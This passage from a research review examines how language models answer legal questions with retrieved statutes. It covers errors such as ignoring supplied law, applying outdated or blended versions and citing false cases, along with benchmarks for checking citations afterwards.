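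Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the retrieved articles than with the correct ones, so results with the correct articles are not always an upper limit. Perhaps the five retrieved articles led to fuller answers than the one article that lawyers typically chose. The models tested are now old, and the model used as judge gave its highest grades to its own answers.

A single score for the whole system can't show whether the search or the model caused a wrong answer. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports raising a score from 30.7 to 36.9 in a competition with a dataset of the same size and format. The last 1.3 points came from filtering, including a step much like routing, in which a language model judged from a statute's name whether the statute could apply. Half of the score measured the search, so the answers may have improved very little.

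The results of these benchmarks conflict partly because their tasks differ. When one passage contains the answer, the main difficulty is finding it. In the Korean fire-safety test, models also made far fewer errors when they had both necessary provisions. To write a German exam essay, a model has to identify many issues and apply dozens of provisions to the facts, and most of that work remains after the search.

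### Errors that the right law doesn't prevent

A model may answer without using the retrieved text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) analysed 2,588 failures by four small models on general questions where the prompt contained the right passage. In 61% to 100% of the failures, depending on the model, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, about as many as LuWen. Larger models also leave much of the supplied law unused. When the prompt contained the correct statutes, the essays in *GPBam* cited at most 41% of the provisions in the reference solutions.

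A model can also quote a rule correctly but misapply it, for example by counting the thirty days in the invented Article 12 from the return of the keys instead of the end of the lease.

Outdated text causes a different error, because the model may follow the text faithfully and still be wrong. Prior and colleagues describe a German tenant who emailed an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. The Civil Code had required a signed letter, but from 1 January 2025 an email was enough. A model that relied on the old text would tell the tenant that the valid objection was invalid. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents made models abandon correct answers. Stating when the old text stopped applying helped the larger models.

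An older version of a statute may govern earlier events, so the newest text isn't always the right one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* notes exceptions to this rule, such as when a newer provision fills a gap in the old law. A court can also change how a provision operates without changing its wording, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out. Then even the correct version of the statute can mislead unless the search also finds the ruling.

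Finally, a model may blend sources that conflict. If the prompt contains both the thirty-day version of Article 12 and a later fourteen-day version, the model might combine them into a rule that neither contains, such as fourteen days for ordinary deposits and thirty for disputed ones. The four benchmarks provide little evidence about this, because the statute collections in *GPBam* and LexRAG hold only current versions, and searches in the other two cover one book or one law at a time.

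### Do stronger models still need a search?

*GPBam* also tested how well 32 models could recite the 100 provisions that German courts cite most. Claude Opus 5 scored 90 out of 100 for matching the official wording, while 26 models scored below 30. Models that recited the law well also tended to write better essays. This may reflect general ability more than memory, because weaker models still fell well short of the best ones when they were given the text.

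The two best models never received the statutes, so *GPBam* can't show whether they would have benefited. Of the seven models that received them, the two weakest gained less than average, so the results don't suggest that retrieval mainly helps weak models. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, benefited from search in the LexPath tests on Chinese market regulation.

An amendment passed after a model was trained isn't in its training data. Prior and colleagues found that performance dropped severely on questions about such amendments when the models had no search. Giving a model the old text and the amendments doesn't reliably fix this. In research cited by *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, models applying amendments to a statute produced exactly the right text 50% of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a series of amendments.

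Even for older law, the reader can't tell whether a model has remembered the text correctly. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of reciting Chinese statutes, even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, mixed text from different articles, gave outdated versions and attached the wrong article numbers. False case citations haven't declined steadily either. In the drafting experiment with eight generations of ChatGPT models, Liu and colleagues found that about 25% of citations were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% with GPT-4o models from mid-2024, and 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases, including less famous ones that are harder to check.

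A model's memory of the law can improve the search. In *KoBLEX* (2025), a model first drafts the provisions it expects to be relevant to a question about Korean law. The system uses these drafts only as search queries, and the answer relies on the real provisions that the search finds. In *GPBam*, fetching provisions by number worked well, which also suggests that models often know which law to look for. The search then supplies the current wording and a source that the reader can open.

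### Checking the citations afterwards

A system can also check an answer after the model writes it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, checks whether each source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether the source supports the claim or only shares its topic.

Checking that a cited case exists is the easiest step, but a missing record doesn't prove that the case is fake. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in a CourtListener lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as fake, while GPT-5 flagged only 25% because it also searched elsewhere.

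Among other errors, GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Search failures explain part of that low rate, because about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or page numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, raised far fewer false alarms. About 76% of its warnings were correct, compared with 41% of GPT-5's, but it found only 63% of the errors, and GPT-5 found 84%.

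*Is this Citation on Point?* tested models with the cited text already in the prompt, so a failed search could not explain their errors. In court opinions, the models caught 95% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught 74% to 93% when the wrong case came from the same document, and 37% to 61% when the citation gave the right case but the wrong page.

Models that caught more wrong-page citations often raised more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the measured rates, GPT-4o would find three of the five and wrongly flag about 33 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would find about two and wrongly flag four. When told to check the cited page itself, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

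A system can check whether a source is still current without relying on a model's judgment. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses a dated list of which documents replaced which, so a program can look up whether a source was out of date on the day in question. This check would have caught ChatLaw's use of a repealed statute if someone had recorded the repeal in the list.

Automatic checks of whether sources support an answer also need testing. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, without seeing the labels given by an automatic tool. The tool's label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Statements that no rule exists were especially hard to label, since there may be nothing to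 cite for them. The annotators saw only the claims that the tool had extracted from each answer, so the test could not detect claims the tool had missed.
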